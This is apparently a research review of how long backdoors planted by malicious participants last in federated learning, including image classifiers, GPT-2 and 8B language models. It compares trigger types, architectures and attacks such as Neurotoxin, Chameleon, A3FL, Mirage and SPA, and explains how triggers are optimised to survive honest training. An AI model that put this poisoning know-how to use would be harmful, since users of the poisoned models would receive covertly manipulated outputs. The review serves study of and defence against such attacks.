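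Mirzadeh and colleagues found that width reduced forgetting in continual learning but depth did not, which makes the idea more plausible. They also give a theoretical example in which two models with the same capacity forget differently. One is a linear model, and the other is a two-layer network without nonlinearities, which can compute the same functions. They prove that, for some pair of tasks, training on the second causes no forgetting of the first in the linear model but can cause some in the two-layer network.

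A small example shows why. Suppose the old task has input (1, 0) and the new task has input (0, 1). A linear model uses a separate weight for each input, so learning the new task leaves the old one intact. Now suppose the model has a hidden unit h = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ and outputs b·h. All three weights start at 1, so the output for the old task is 1. If the new task requires an output of 0.25, gradient descent with small steps lowers both a₂ and b to 0.5. This halves the old task's output, a₁b, because both tasks use b.

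An added layer can create more shared weights of this kind, and honest training could damage a backdoor by changing them. Mirzadeh and colleagues also show that forgetting can become more severe if the hidden layer is too narrow. Their example uses two ordinary tasks and omits nonlinearities, so it supports a possible mechanism but doesn't predict how long a backdoor would last.

Width does not always reduce forgetting, however. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) trained VGGs, ResNets and DenseNets of different widths on one subset of CIFAR-10's classes and then on another. The wider networks performed better on each task, but the percentage drop in accuracy on the first task hardly depended on width, even though parameter counts varied about tenfold. The networks were trained for 30 passes over each task's data, compared with five or ten in the experiments by Mirzadeh and colleagues.

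The longer training may explain the difference, and honest federated training soon reaches a similar length. If ten of 100 devices each make two passes over their own data per round, 150 rounds take about as much computation as 30 passes over the whole dataset. The two kinds of training are hard to equate, though, because federated training averages the devices' updates.

### How readily different networks learn a backdoor

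Experiments outside federated learning compare more architectures, but mainly on how readily they learn a backdoor. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored image classifiers from pretrained versions of ResNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They varied the trigger's size, position and colour and the share of poisoned images. AlexNet, an older convolutional network, was more resistant than the others.

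A network's resistance to backdoors doesn't simply depend on its size. The standard AlexNet has about 61 million parameters, whereas GoogLeNet has fewer than 7 million. Pretraining complicates the comparison because researchers often freeze a pretrained network's convolutional layers and train only the rest. The number of weights that the attacker's data can change may then matter more than the total.

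Federated language models provide a closer test of trainable capacity. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies a malicious server that plants backdoors in question-answering systems built on two models of about eight billion parameters each. Some experiments used LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix and trains two smaller matrices whose product is added to it. The smaller matrices' shared dimension, the rank r, limits how complex the addition can be. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full training changes 16.8 million weights, while LoRA trains 8.4 million at r = 1,024 and 4.2 million at r = 512.

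Planting the backdoor was noticeably harder at rank 512 than at rank 1,024 or with full training, especially in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The underlying model was the same size in each case, so the difference came from how much of it could change. The paper attributes the difficulty to harder optimisation and less capacity to absorb the backdoor. A low rank would also restrict honest devices, so a backdoor, once planted, might not fade any faster.

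### Small models as a defence

The server chooses the architecture, so it could in principle choose a network too small to hold a backdoor. Wang and colleagues warned that this might reduce main-task accuracy. A small network would probably also lose rare but legitimate knowledge. If it cannot retain a false label for an unusual aeroplane, it may also have trouble retaining the correct one, which would mostly harm users with unusual data.

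Even a very small network, such as ResNet20, can hold a backdoor. Lachnit and Karame tested several attacks on ResNet20 with the training settings from the original attack papers and no defence. They ran the attacks for 100 rounds, then tracked the backdoors for 1,000 rounds.

| Attack on ResNet20 | 50% lifespan | Average main-task accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 1,000 rounds | 86.9% |
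| Chameleon | 312 rounds | 90.5% |
| FCBA | 237 rounds | 83.5% |
| DarkFed | 0 rounds | 85.1% |

A3FL's backdoor was still above the threshold when the measurement ended. Chameleon's backdoor lasted 312 rounds, which is within the range of 208 to 1,106 rounds that Dai and Li measured for different triggers in ResNet18, a network with about forty times as many parameters. This overlap shows that a fortyfold reduction in parameters doesn't reliably make a backdoor short-lived, but it doesn't prove that size is irrelevant, because the triggers and attack windows differ.

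A backdoor may need so little capacity that a network small enough to exclude it would be too small for the main task. Dai and Li planted one with seven poisoned photographs, while the main task requires a network to distinguish thousands of varied images. Changing how the honest devices train seems more promising, since it cut the lifespan of A3FL's backdoor in ResNet20 from at least 1,000 rounds to at most 14 without changing the network.

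## How pixel-pattern and semantic triggers differ

On CIFAR-10, a fixed pixel pattern produced a longer-lasting backdoor than any of the natural car features Dai and Li tested, under every attack they used. The gap narrows or disappears when the pattern's position varies, when the pattern is barely visible, or when the natural feature looks much the same in every photograph. Persistence seems to depend more on how clearly the trigger distinguishes poisoned images from clean ones than on whether someone edited the images.

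### Lifespans in ResNet18

The table gives the 50% lifespans, in rounds, that Dai and Li measured in ResNet18. The attacker wanted the model to label all the poisoned images as birds.

| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Attack window | Baseline | Neurotoxin | Anticipate | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixel pattern | 40 | 912 | 1,068 | 837 | 1,501 |
| Pixel pattern, moving slightly | 40 | 646 | 664 | 358 | 833 |
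| Pixel pattern, moving widely | 40 | 438 | 545 | 498 | 720 |
| Cars in front of striped walls | 230 | 205 | 216 | 283 | 1,106 |
| Green cars | 230 | 74 | 76 | 20 | 264 |
| Cars with racing stripes | 230 | 70 | 40 | 5 | 208 |

The fixed pattern lasted 1.4 times as long as the striped walls with Chameleon and 4.9 times as long with Neurotoxin. It lasted between 6 and 42 times as long as the green cars.

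The attacker had 230 rounds to train the semantic backdoors but only 40 for the pixel pattern, so the results probably understate the pixel pattern's advantage. The longer window should have helped the semantic backdoors, because the attacker could train them for longer and left later, when honest updates tend to be smaller.

An attacker can add a pixel pattern to any image, but images that contain a semantic trigger have to be found. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who chose the three car features, found only 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of striped walls in CIFAR-10. They held back three images of each kind and measured backdoor accuracy on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of them. If Dai and Li tested their semantic backdoors in the same way, each lifespan depends on three images, and the backdoor could drop below the threshold as soon as the network classified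 two of them correctly. But scarcity alone doesn't explain the short lifespans, because the striped walls gave the longest-lived semantic backdoor despite having the fewest images.

### The original comparison

Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared the two kinds of trigger in 2018 and described the results as similar. They used a slimmed-down ResNet18 with 2.7 million parameters, and their attacker replaced the global model in a single round. The attacker added the pixel pattern to five images in each batch of 64. The attacker also needed 20,000 ordinary images, because with fewer the network labelled most images as birds. Among the semantic triggers, striped walls worked better than green cars, and the researchers suspected this was because green cars were closer to the honest devices' data.

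They published curves but no lifespans, and followed the backdoors for only 95 rounds after the attack. With Dai and Li's baseline attack, the fixed pattern lasted 912 rounds and the striped walls 205, so both would still have been working after 95 rounds. The two papers' results are therefore compatible, although their attacks differ.

### Why an added mark can last longer

Dai and Li explain the difference using interferers, which are honest images with the same true class as the poisoned ones. The network can easily distinguish poisoned images by a pixel pattern that appears in no honest image. A green car is harder to distinguish because it shares most of its features with other cars.

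The final layer shows why this similarity matters. It computes a score for each class from an image's embedding. Suppose an honest device trains on an ordinary car with embedding z. One step of gradient descent on the final layer's weights, with learning rate η, raises the "car" score of a poisoned image with embedding z′ by

η (1 − p) z · z′

where p is the probability of "car" that the network already gives the ordinary image. If both embeddings have length one and their dot product is 0.9, the poisoned image's "car" score rises three times as fast as it would with a dot product of 0.3. The calculation covers only the final layer, and honest training changes the embeddings as well.

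The number of interferers seems to matter less than their similarity to the poisoned images. Dai and Li added the pixel pattern to randomly chosen images from every class, so by their definition every honest image except the birds was an interferer. The pixel-pattern backdoor lasted longer than the semantic ones even though interferers made up nine tenths of the data, compared with one tenth (the cars) for the semantic triggers.

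They also tested a source-specific trigger, which uses a fixed pixel pattern but changes the label only for images from certain classes, and a blended trigger, which mixes faint random noise into the whole image.

| Trigger | Baseline | Neurotoxin | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixel pattern, any class | 912 | 1,068 | 1,501 |
| Fixed pixel pattern, source-specific | 627 | 949 | 1,566 |
| Blended noise | 40 | 60 | 184 |

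The source-specific backdoor has fewer interferers, but it lasted only slightly longer with Chameleon and 31% less time with the baseline. This may be because the network had to recognise the image's true class as well as the mark.

The blended backdoor disappeared sooner than the green-car backdoor under all three attacks, even though its trigger is also an edit to the image. Its poisoned images look almost identical to the originals, which fits the explanation based on similarity. But images that look alike to a person may have quite different embeddings, and Dai and Li didn't measure the embeddings. They also don't give the dataset or attack window for the source-specific and blended triggers, so the comparison with the first table is only approximate.

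The two kinds of trigger also respond differently to β, Chameleon's extra weight on images with the attacker's target label. When Dai and Li raised β from 3 to 12, the backdoor with the widely moving pixel pattern lasted longer at each increase, while the one with racing stripes lasted longest at 4. They argue that the network easily separates pixel-marked images from interferers, so the attacker can focus on pulling them towards the facilitators, the real birds. Cars with racing stripes are harder to separate from other cars, and too strong a pull towards the birds interferes with that separation.

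The loss function gives no obvious reason for the two aims to conflict. The term for each poisoned car pulls it towards the birds and pushes it away from all images with other labels, including cars, so a larger weight should strengthen both effects. The published formula also places β inside the logarithm, where it would only add a constant, since log(βr) = log β + log r, and could not affect training. The code presumably applies it differently. The measured difference between the two triggers may be real, but the explanation needs a direct test.

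Another advantage of pixel patterns is that an attacker can tune them. The attack in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* alternates between adjusting the pattern to make the backdoor task more distinct from the main task and training the model on the adjusted pattern. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, point out that an attacker cannot tune a natural feature this way. Adding sunglasses to a face is a discrete edit, so the attacker cannot use gradients to improve it.

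### Fixed and varying triggers

In Dai and Li's moving patterns, the central pixel stays in place and four surrounding pixels change position from image to image. Each of the four has a horizontal distance from the centre of

r · u + 1

where r is a maximum range and u is a random number between 0 and p_d. The vertical distance follows the same rule. With r = 10, for example, the distance would vary from 1 to 2 pixels at p_d = 0.1, the slight movement in the table, and from 1 to 6 pixels at p_d = 0.5, the wide movement.

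Most of the loss came with the slight movement. Chameleon's lifespan fell from 1,501 rounds to 833 with the slight movement and to 720 with the wide one. The lifespans of the baseline and Neurotoxin also fell at each step. Anticipate's fell to 358 rounds and then rose to 498, but the rise may be due to chance, since each lifespan appears to come from a single run.

Dai and Li attribute both the effect of movement and the shorter lifespan of the racing-stripe backdoor to variation in the trigger, which makes it harder for the network to learn one feature that all the poisoned images share. Both moving pixel patterns outlasted the striped-wall backdoor with three of the four attacks, but the striped-wall backdoor outlasted both with Chameleon.

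Spreading a pixel pattern across the image does not weaken the backdoor if each part stays in a fixed place. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, compared attacks in which each malicious device trains on one piece of the pattern with attacks in which the same number of devices all train on the complete pattern. Splitting the pattern brought no gain when the pieces were close together. With the pieces at the corners of the image, the split pattern had higher backdoor accuracy after 100 honest rounds in every repetition on CIFAR-10, and its advantage across all the datasets tested was as large as 18.5 percentage points. Dai and Li's result is therefore more likely to come from the unpredictable positions of the pixels than from the distance between them.

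### Rare images and other datasets

Dai and Li's remaining ResNet18 results cover edge-case images, a dataset with more classes, and handwritten characters (EMNIST). Some use a 60% threshold, at which a lifespan cannot be longer than at 50%.

| Dataset and trigger | Attack window | Threshold | Baseline | Neurotoxin | Anticipate | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Southwest planes | 230 | 60% | 336 | 75 | 349 | 339 |
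| CIFAR-100, trucks in front of striped walls | 100 | 60% | 170 | 297 | 623 | 625 |
| CIFAR-100, bicycles on black backgrounds | 150 | 50% | 133 | 112 | 229 | 661 |
| EMNIST, fixed pixel pattern | 60 | 50% | 193 | 336 | 40 | 427 |

Dai and Li conclude that the backdoor triggered by photographs of Southwest planes, which are edge-case images, lasts longer on average than the other semantic backdoors in CIFAR-10. They suggest that these photographs have less in common with ordinary planes, so honest clients' training on planes affects the backdoor less. Averaged over the four attacks, the Southwest backdoor lasted 275 rounds, compared with 214 for the three car features. But the striped-wall feature alone averaged 453 rounds, and the Southwest backdoor lasted only 75 rounds with Neurotoxin.

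Wang and colleagues tested how much rarity matters by giving honest devices some of the edge-case images with correct labels. They compared an attacker who held all of these images with one who held half and one who held a tenth. In all five tasks, the attack became less effective as honest devices received more of the images, although it was still fairly strong when honest devices held half. The experiment shows that correctly labelled copies counteract a backdoor, but it doesn't measure how long a backdoor lasts after the attacker leaves, because the attacker kept taking part.

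In a next-word predictor trained by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, backdoors with unusual trigger sentences also tended to last longer than those with common ones. Word embeddings make up 94% of that model's weights, and each device updates only the embeddings of words in its own data. Zhang and colleagues found that Neurotoxin improved on the baseline most for ordinary phrases and less for a trigger that included the edge-case phrase "Roads in Athens". This makes sense if honest devices rarely update the weights for a rare phrase, because the attacker then gains less by avoiding frequently updated weights.

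In another test, Zhang and colleagues shortened the trigger from three words to two and then one. The baseline's lifespan fell from 78 rounds to 54 and then 32, while Neurotoxin's fell from 123 to 93 and then rose to 122. The shorter triggers were less distinctive, but the network also had to produce more of the sentence, so either change could explain the baseline's decline.

Dai and Li's argument that CIFAR-100 contains fewer interferers applies equally to facilitators. Going from 10 to 100 equally large classes shrinks both the true class and the target class from 10% of the data to 1%. By their account, having fewer facilitators should shorten the backdoor's life, and their theory doesn't establish whether this effect is larger or smaller than the effect of having fewer interferers.

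Striped walls appear behind cars in CIFAR-10 and behind trucks in CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 backdoor lasted longer than the CIFAR-10 one with Anticipate (623 rounds against 283) and Neurotoxin (297 against 216), but much less time with Chameleon (625 against 1,106). The higher threshold for CIFAR-100 may explain part of that drop, but probably not most of it.

The dataset can matter as much as the kind of trigger. With the baseline, a fixed pixel pattern lasted 193 rounds on EMNIST. That was about a fifth as long as it lasted on CIFAR-10, and slightly less than the striped-wall trigger lasted there. Backdoors don't always fade sooner on simple images, though. Lian and colleagues report that after 120 honest rounds, FCBA, which also uses a pixel pattern, had a backdoor accuracy of 99.5% on handwritten digits, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs.

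### Realistic triggers in recent work

Several 2026 papers study triggers that could plausibly appear in a real scene, but most measure backdoor accuracy only while the attacker is still participating.

SABLE, the attack in *Beyond Corner Patches*, uses an image-editing model to add sunglasses to faces or a small blue cap above stop signs. An attacker could also use real sunglasses or attach a real cap, so the trigger is a digital edit in training but could be a physical object later. SABLE trains on pairs consisting of an original image x and its edited version x′, with an additional loss

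max(0, δ − ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²)

where φ is the embedding and δ a chosen margin. If δ = 4 and the squared distance is 1, the loss is 3, and it reaches zero once the squared distance is at least 4. The original photograph is an extreme case of an interferer because it differs from the poisoned image only in the trigger. A moderate weight on this loss worked best, and too large a weight reduced backdoor accuracy, much as Chameleon's racing-stripes backdoor did best with a moderate β.

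Herath and colleagues simulated eight devices, two of them malicious, and all eight took part in every round. They averaged backdoor accuracy over the last ten rounds, while the attackers were still taking part. They conclude that tests with artificial corner patches can make defences look stronger than they are. But SABLE and the simpler attack in their results both use natural triggers, so the experiments don't compare natural triggers with patches.

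In a second paper, *Color Matters* (2026), the same three researchers varied only the trigger's colour. A ResNet18 classified hair colour in celebrity photographs, and the attackers added black or white masks or sunglasses. Each table cell gives backdoor accuracy after 200 rounds without a server defence.

| Trigger | Attacker's aim | Black trigger | White trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | black hair labelled blond | 84.7% | 91.7% |
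| Mask | blond hair labelled black | 99.9% | 91.3% |
| Sunglasses | black hair labelled blond | 87.9% | 94.1% |
| Sunglasses | blond hair labelled black | 96.6% | 93.0% |

The colour closer to the target class was more effective in all four cases, by 3.6 to 8.6 percentage points. It was also more effective when the server discarded updates that differed too much from the others. When the paper says that the colour effect "persists", it means that the effect holds under this defence, not that the backdoor lasts longer. If similarity to facilitators prolongs a backdoor, a white mask should also give a longer lifespan than a black one when the target is blond hair, but nobody appears to have tested this.

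*CACTUS* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) uses natural triggers in decentralised federated learning, where devices exchange models directly instead of sending updates to a server. The triggers include a cough in a speech recording and sunglasses on a face. The attack computes how the trigger shifts the embeddings of target-class examples, then applies the same shift to examples of other classes. With three malicious devices out of ten and ordinary averaging, backdoor accuracy on speech rose from 3.7% in round 5 to 95.4% in round 20. Training ended there with the attackers still present, so the results don't show how long the backdoor would last after they left.

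*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) is an exception, as it measures how long a natural trigger lasts after the attack. Four organisations trained a detector for crimes and accidents in surveillance video, and one of them taught it to treat such events as normal in low light. With ordinary averaging and only intermittent poisoning, the backdoor stayed above 25% accuracy for an average of 336 rounds after the attack. A detector without a backdoor would also miss some events in dark footage, so some of this measured accuracy may reflect ordinary errors.

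Kaur and colleagues also found that a stronger backdoor doesn't always last longer. Continuous attacks reached an average peak accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 56.7% for intermittent ones. But in the setting where the attacker changed the fewest weights, the continuous backdoor fell below 25% for good after 53 rounds and the intermittent one after 250. They tested no artificial trigger, so we can't tell from their results how long a low-light backdoor lasts compared with a pixel-pattern one in the same detector.

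Some studies of triggers other than natural ones also lack measurements after the attack. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of attacks by several cooperating devices and found that 12 reported no period of training with only honest devices.

### Trigger type and architecture

Dai and Li tested pixel patterns only in ResNet18. They compared ResNet18 with ResNet34 and VGG16 with VGG19 using only semantic triggers, so their results don't show how depth affects the lifespan of a pixel pattern.

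Separate experiments suggest that the network family may affect both kinds of trigger in the same direction. Among the three networks Lachnit and Karame compared, their pixel-pattern backdoor lasted longest in the VGG network, and Dai and Li's semantic bicycle backdoor lasted at least as long in VGG16 as in ResNet18. However, the experiments used different attacks and datasets and compared VGG with different networks, so they can't show whether the effect is equally large for both triggers.

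Lian and colleagues varied both the layout of a pixel pattern and the architecture. Corner pieces outperformed the complete pattern after 100 honest rounds in both ResNet18 and VGG11, an 11-layer network without residual connections, so the advantage doesn't depend on those connections. But 100 rounds is a small fraction of the lifespans Dai and Li measured for pixel patterns, and the experiment included no semantic trigger.

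For semantic triggers, *Beyond Corner Patches* compares two architectures on the hair-colour task. With ordinary averaging, SABLE reached a backdoor accuracy of 81.3% in ResNet18 and 91.7% in VGG16. This difference is weak evidence about persistence, because the attackers were still present and VGG16 also had slightly higher main-task accuracy.

Feng and Stiller suggest that larger models may drift further apart on different devices, which would hinder a backdoor's spread between them. When they increased the number of devices from 10 to 50, average backdoor accuracy fell from 51.2% to 6.0% in a ResNet18 trained to recognise speech, but rose from 25.7% to 30.1% in a small fully connected network trained to detect malware. However, the two networks also had different tasks and triggers, either of which could explain the different results.

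Other attack studies cover both trigger type and architecture but do not settle the question. *SPA* reports consistent performance across several kinds of trigger and also tests several architectures. *Infighting in the Dark* tests its optimised triggers in shallow and deep networks, but only while the attackers are active.

Testing a fixed pixel pattern would help show why semantic backdoors usually fade sooner in deeper networks. A deeper network may both separate poisoned images from interferers better and erase backdoors faster. ResNet18 probably separates pixel-marked images well already, so ResNet34 could improve little on it. If the pixel-pattern backdoor still faded much sooner in ResNet34, faster erasure would be the more likely cause.

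The experiment would need both triggers in both networks. If P is the lifespan of the pixel pattern and S that of the semantic trigger, the interaction between trigger type and depth is

log(S₃₄ / S₁₈) − log(P₃₄ / P₁₈)

where the subscripts give the network's depth. Suppose depth reduces the semantic lifespan from 200 rounds to 100 and the pixel-pattern lifespan from 1,000 to 500. The result is zero, because depth halves both. If the pixel pattern still lasted 1,000 rounds in ResNet34, the result would be −log 2, which would mean that depth harms only the semantic backdoor. Training would have to continue for well over 1,500 rounds after the attack, since in a shorter experiment the pixel pattern might survive to the end in both networks and appear unaffected by depth.

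## Whether attacks developed on small models work on larger ones

Researchers designed most of the attacks compared so far on small networks, typically a ResNet18 with about 11 million parameters. When they rerun the attacks on somewhat larger networks, the attacks usually implant backdoors just as well. How long the backdoors last is much less certain. A comparison of two language models suggests that backdoors last longer in the larger one, while Dai and Li's comparison of ResNets mostly suggests the opposite.

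### Three meanings of transfer

An attack can transfer to a larger model in three senses. The method may still work when the attacker reruns it on the larger model, training a new backdoor and, if the method tunes its trigger, tuning a new trigger as well. A trigger optimised on one network may also work on another. Finally, the backdoor may last about as long in the large network as in the small one, for example about 200 rounds in each.

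Most papers test only whether an attack works when rerun on a larger network, judging by backdoor accuracy when the attack ends. Suppose an attack reaches 99% in two networks, and each honest round then removes 0.1% of the remaining backdoor accuracy in the small network and 5% in the large one. Both attacks would be reported as 99% successful, but backdoor accuracy would fall to 50% after about 680 rounds in the small network and 13 in the large one.

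Attackers in federated learning rarely need to reuse a trigger from another network, because the server sends the current global model to every participating device. Reuse would matter to an attacker who has to prepare a physical trigger in advance, such as a printed sticker. It would also matter if the server later replaced the global model with a larger one trained from scratch. That would remove the weights that held the backdoor, so the old trigger would work only if it could also make an unpoisoned network misclassify inputs.

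### From an LSTM to GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues tested Neurotoxin on five networks. They used LeNet, a very small convolutional network, for handwritten digits, ResNet9 for digits and letters, and ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used a two-layer LSTM for tweets, film reviews and Reddit comments. They also trained GPT-2, a transformer with 120 million parameters, on the Reddit comments, the only dataset on which they compared a small network with a much larger one. An LSTM of this design has about 11 million parameters, roughly a tenth as many as GPT-2, if it has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and shares its input and output embeddings.

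The attacker took part for 40 rounds and taught the models to complete certain phrases with insults. The table gives the 50% lifespans in the LSTM, in rounds.

| Subject of the trigger phrase | Baseline | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| People in particular places | 11 | 67 |
| People of particular skin colours | 17 | 70 |
| Roads in particular places | 18 | 54 |

For GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues published curves of backdoor accuracy but no lifespans. After the attack, the baseline's backdoor accuracy was much higher in GPT-2 than in the LSTM, and they concluded that backdoors are harder to erase from large-capacity models. Neurotoxin also worked in GPT-2 but improved little on the baseline, which they attribute to how easily the baseline planted its backdoor there. Another possible reason is that honest training hardly disturbed the baseline's backdoor, so Neurotoxin gained little by avoiding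 the weights that honest training updates most.

GPT-2 and the LSTM differ in more than size. GPT-2 predicted 28.7% of next words correctly before any federated training, so it must already have been pretrained. The LSTM predicted 16.7% correctly after 2,000 federated rounds. Ramasesh and colleagues found a clear benefit of size only in pretrained networks, so pretraining could account for much of GPT-2's advantage. The attacks also started at different points, round 2,000 for the LSTM and round 0 for GPT-2.

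It isn't clear whether the backdoor's accuracy in GPT-2 ever fell below 50%. Zhang and colleagues list GPT-2's main-task accuracy when backdoor accuracy reached that threshold, which implies that it did. But the six values, for three triggers and two attacks, all lie between 30.63% and 30.65%. Six backdoors would probably not fade at the same moment, so the values may come from the end of the experiment.

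GPT-2 comes in several sizes, from about 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with the same basic design and similar pretraining. Attacking each size at the same round, then continuing training until the backdoor faded, would test the effect of size far better than comparing GPT-2 with an LSTM.

### Claims of independence from architecture

More recent attacks adapt the trigger to the network, which should make them easier to rerun on other networks. A3FL, for example, optimises its trigger to keep working even on a copy of the model that the attacker has trained to unlearn the trigger.

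Mirage, the attack in *Infighting in the Dark*, trains a small classifier on the global model's features to distinguish triggered images from real images of the target class. It then adjusts the trigger so that this classifier labels triggered images as real ones. Another loss term makes each triggered image's features less similar to those of the original image. In *SPA*, a related attack, the attacker searches for a trigger that already pushes the current global model towards the target class, then trains the model to give triggered images embeddings distributed like those of the target class.

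Both papers test ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG11, VGG19 and MobileNetV2. Mirage's backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 97.7% in MobileNetV2 to 99.8% in VGG19, and *Infighting in the Dark* concludes that the attack is not sensitive to the model's structure. SPA's backdoor accuracy exceeded 98% in all five networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs.

The differences between networks are too small to mean much. *Infighting in the Dark* gives Mirage's backdoor accuracy in ResNet18 as 99.5% in one table and 98.8% in others, for what appears to be the same experiment. That gap is almost as large as the one between ResNet18 and VGG19. The two papers also don't confirm each other independently, because they share three authors and many of the results for competing attacks. They do differ on A3FL, whose average accuracy against an undefended server is 99.5% in one and 95.6% in the other.

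Both attacks did slightly better in more accurate networks. For Mirage, MobileNetV2 had the lowest main-task accuracy (85.4%, compared with 91% to 94% for the others) and the lowest backdoor accuracy. *Mirage* attributes this to poor features, which make the attacker's classifier less useful. *SPA* reports a similar correlation and suggests that better networks represent the target class more clearly, which gives the attacker better-defined features to imitate. If so, larger networks that are also more accurate might be easier targets for these attacks. But in their usual small-image versions, the largest of the five networks has only about 21 million parameters, twice as many as ResNet18.

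Neither paper reports persistence across the five networks. Mirage, SPA and A3FL stayed above 90% for about 900 rounds in tests that used only the default ResNet18.

| Attack | Networks tested | Measured after the attacker left |
|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | LeNet, ResNet9, ResNet18, LSTM, GPT-2 | all five, but GPT-2 only as curves |
| Mirage | ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG11, VGG19, MobileNetV2 | ResNet18 |
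| SPA | the same five as Mirage | ResNet18 |

The ResNet34 results for Mirage and SPA were recorded as the attack ended, so they don't contradict Dai and Li, whose baseline and Neurotoxin backdoors disappeared from that network within 13 rounds. Those backdoors must also have worked when the attacker left, or they would have had no lifespan.

A method that plants its backdoor well does not necessarily produce the longest-lasting backdoor. Chameleon's backdoors lasted longest in both of Dai and Li's depth comparisons. In the main experiment in *SPA*, where a single attacker took part in only about ten rounds, Chameleon reached a backdoor accuracy of 48.8% in ResNet18, compared with 63.8% for Neurotoxin and 98.9% for A3FL. Ten rounds may be too few for Chameleon.

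The rapid decline of older attacks in the Mirage experiment is also hard to generalise, because the three attackers competed for one model and usually only one of them succeeded with the older attacks. All the attacks also blended their trigger faintly into the whole image, and backdoors with fixed triggers of this kind were short-lived in Dai and Li's experiments too.

### Triggers that fool an unpoisoned model

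An optimised trigger can work on some images without any backdoor. Dao and colleagues tested IBA, an attack that trains a second network to generate its triggers. On CIFAR-10, the model gave up to 60% of triggered images the attacker's label before the attacker had poisoned it. The trigger acted as an adversarial perturbation, a change to the image that exploits features the network has learned from honest data.

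Lifespan is hard to interpret for attacks whose trigger can fool a clean model. If a trigger fools a clean model 60% of the time, backdoor accuracy can stay above 50% indefinitely, even after honest training has erased everything the network learned from the attacker. Mirage and SPA stayed above 90%, but it is unclear how much of that came from the trigger alone. Testing the same trigger on a model trained for the same number of rounds without an attacker would give a baseline to subtract.

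Much of SPA's success comes from optimising the trigger. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 68.1% with a fixed blended trigger and 99.9% with an optimised one. With pixel patterns, the figures were 54.0% and 97.9%. A trigger optimised on another network might therefore work much less well than one optimised on the target network. The gap could be smaller than in these results, because adversarial perturbations made for one network often work on others too.

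The effect of depth may also differ between fixed and optimised triggers. A fixed trigger stops working when the network forgets an association that only the attacker's training created. An optimised trigger that imitates the target class can keep working as long as honest training preserves the features it imitates, which is likely because those features help the network recognise that class. Dai and Li's ResNet34 experiments used natural features of photographs as triggers, which the attacker didn't optimise, so the results may not predict how long A3FL or Mirage would last on that network.

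### When devices train only the last layers

Changing which layers the devices train can matter more than changing the network. In federated transfer learning, the server trains a network on public data and freezes its convolutional layers, so the devices train only the fully connected layers at the end. *Let's Focus* (Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary attacks largely failed in this setting. With ten devices, three of them malicious, and a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, attacks using three kinds of fixed trigger reached backdoor accuracies of 13% to 19%, and the A3FL attack reached 31.2%.

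They explain that the frozen layers never learned to detect the trigger, so most of it is lost before it reaches the layers that the attacker can train. Their "focused" attack avoids this problem by imitating features that the frozen layers already recognise. It uses Grad-CAM to find the parts of an image that most influence the classification, and places the trigger there. It then adjusts the trigger's pixels until triggered images produce gradients similar to those of real images of the target class.

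| Dataset | ResNet18 | VGG16 | Small convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Traffic signs | 86.5% | 85.5% | 90.0% |

Arazzi and colleagues attribute the slightly lower figures for VGG16 to its greater depth and number of parameters, but VGG16 has fewer layers than ResNet18, and the gap on traffic signs is only one percentage point. The attacker also built a new trigger for each network, so the table shows that the method can be repeated on a different network, but not whether a trigger built for one network would work on another.

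The results do not include backdoor lifespans. The attack also may not depend much on what the network learns from the attacker, because the trigger covers the main object in the picture with features of another class, which could mislead an unpoisoned classifier too. Consistent with this, the attack's success rate exceeded 60% on every dataset even when only one device in 100 was malicious. A test with no malicious devices would show how much the poisoning contributes.

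### Benchmarks with one network per dataset

The benchmark by Dao and colleagues runs many attacks under the same conditions, but it assigns one network to each dataset, so it doesn't compare models on the same dataset. It uses LeNet for handwriting, ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, an LSTM for Reddit, and the compact transformer ALBERT for tweets. Dao and colleagues kept every model below 20 million parameters because phones and similar devices have limited computing power.

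The table gives 50% lifespans without a special defence. Training ended 300 rounds after the attack, so a value of 299 means the backdoor was still working at the end.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Handwritten characters, LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixel pattern | 263 | 48 |
| Edge-case images | 0 | 198 |
| A3FL | 299 | 40 |
| IBA | 299 | 299 |

The fixed pattern and A3FL lasted much longer in ResNet18, the larger network, than in LeNet, but the edge-case backdoor lasted much longer in LeNet. Its accuracy in ResNet18 peaked at 50.5%, so that network had barely learned it. Dao and colleagues think A3FL did worse on handwriting because small greyscale images leave less room to optimise a trigger, but LeNet's small size could also be responsible. Running LeNet on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 on the handwriting data would separate the two explanations.

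The Neurotoxin experiments show how much the dataset can affect a backdoor's lifespan in the same network. With the baseline attack, a backdoor in ResNet18 that mislabelled one ordinary class as another lasted 116 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 943 on CIFAR-100. With Neurotoxin, it lasted 279 and 1,723. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to each honest device having less data related to the backdoor in CIFAR-100. LeNet, the smallest network they used, kept an edge-case backdoor in handwritten digits for thousands of rounds with Neurotoxin. Ranking these networks by backdoor lifespan could therefore suggest that small networks retain backdoors best, even though the datasets and backdoors also differed.

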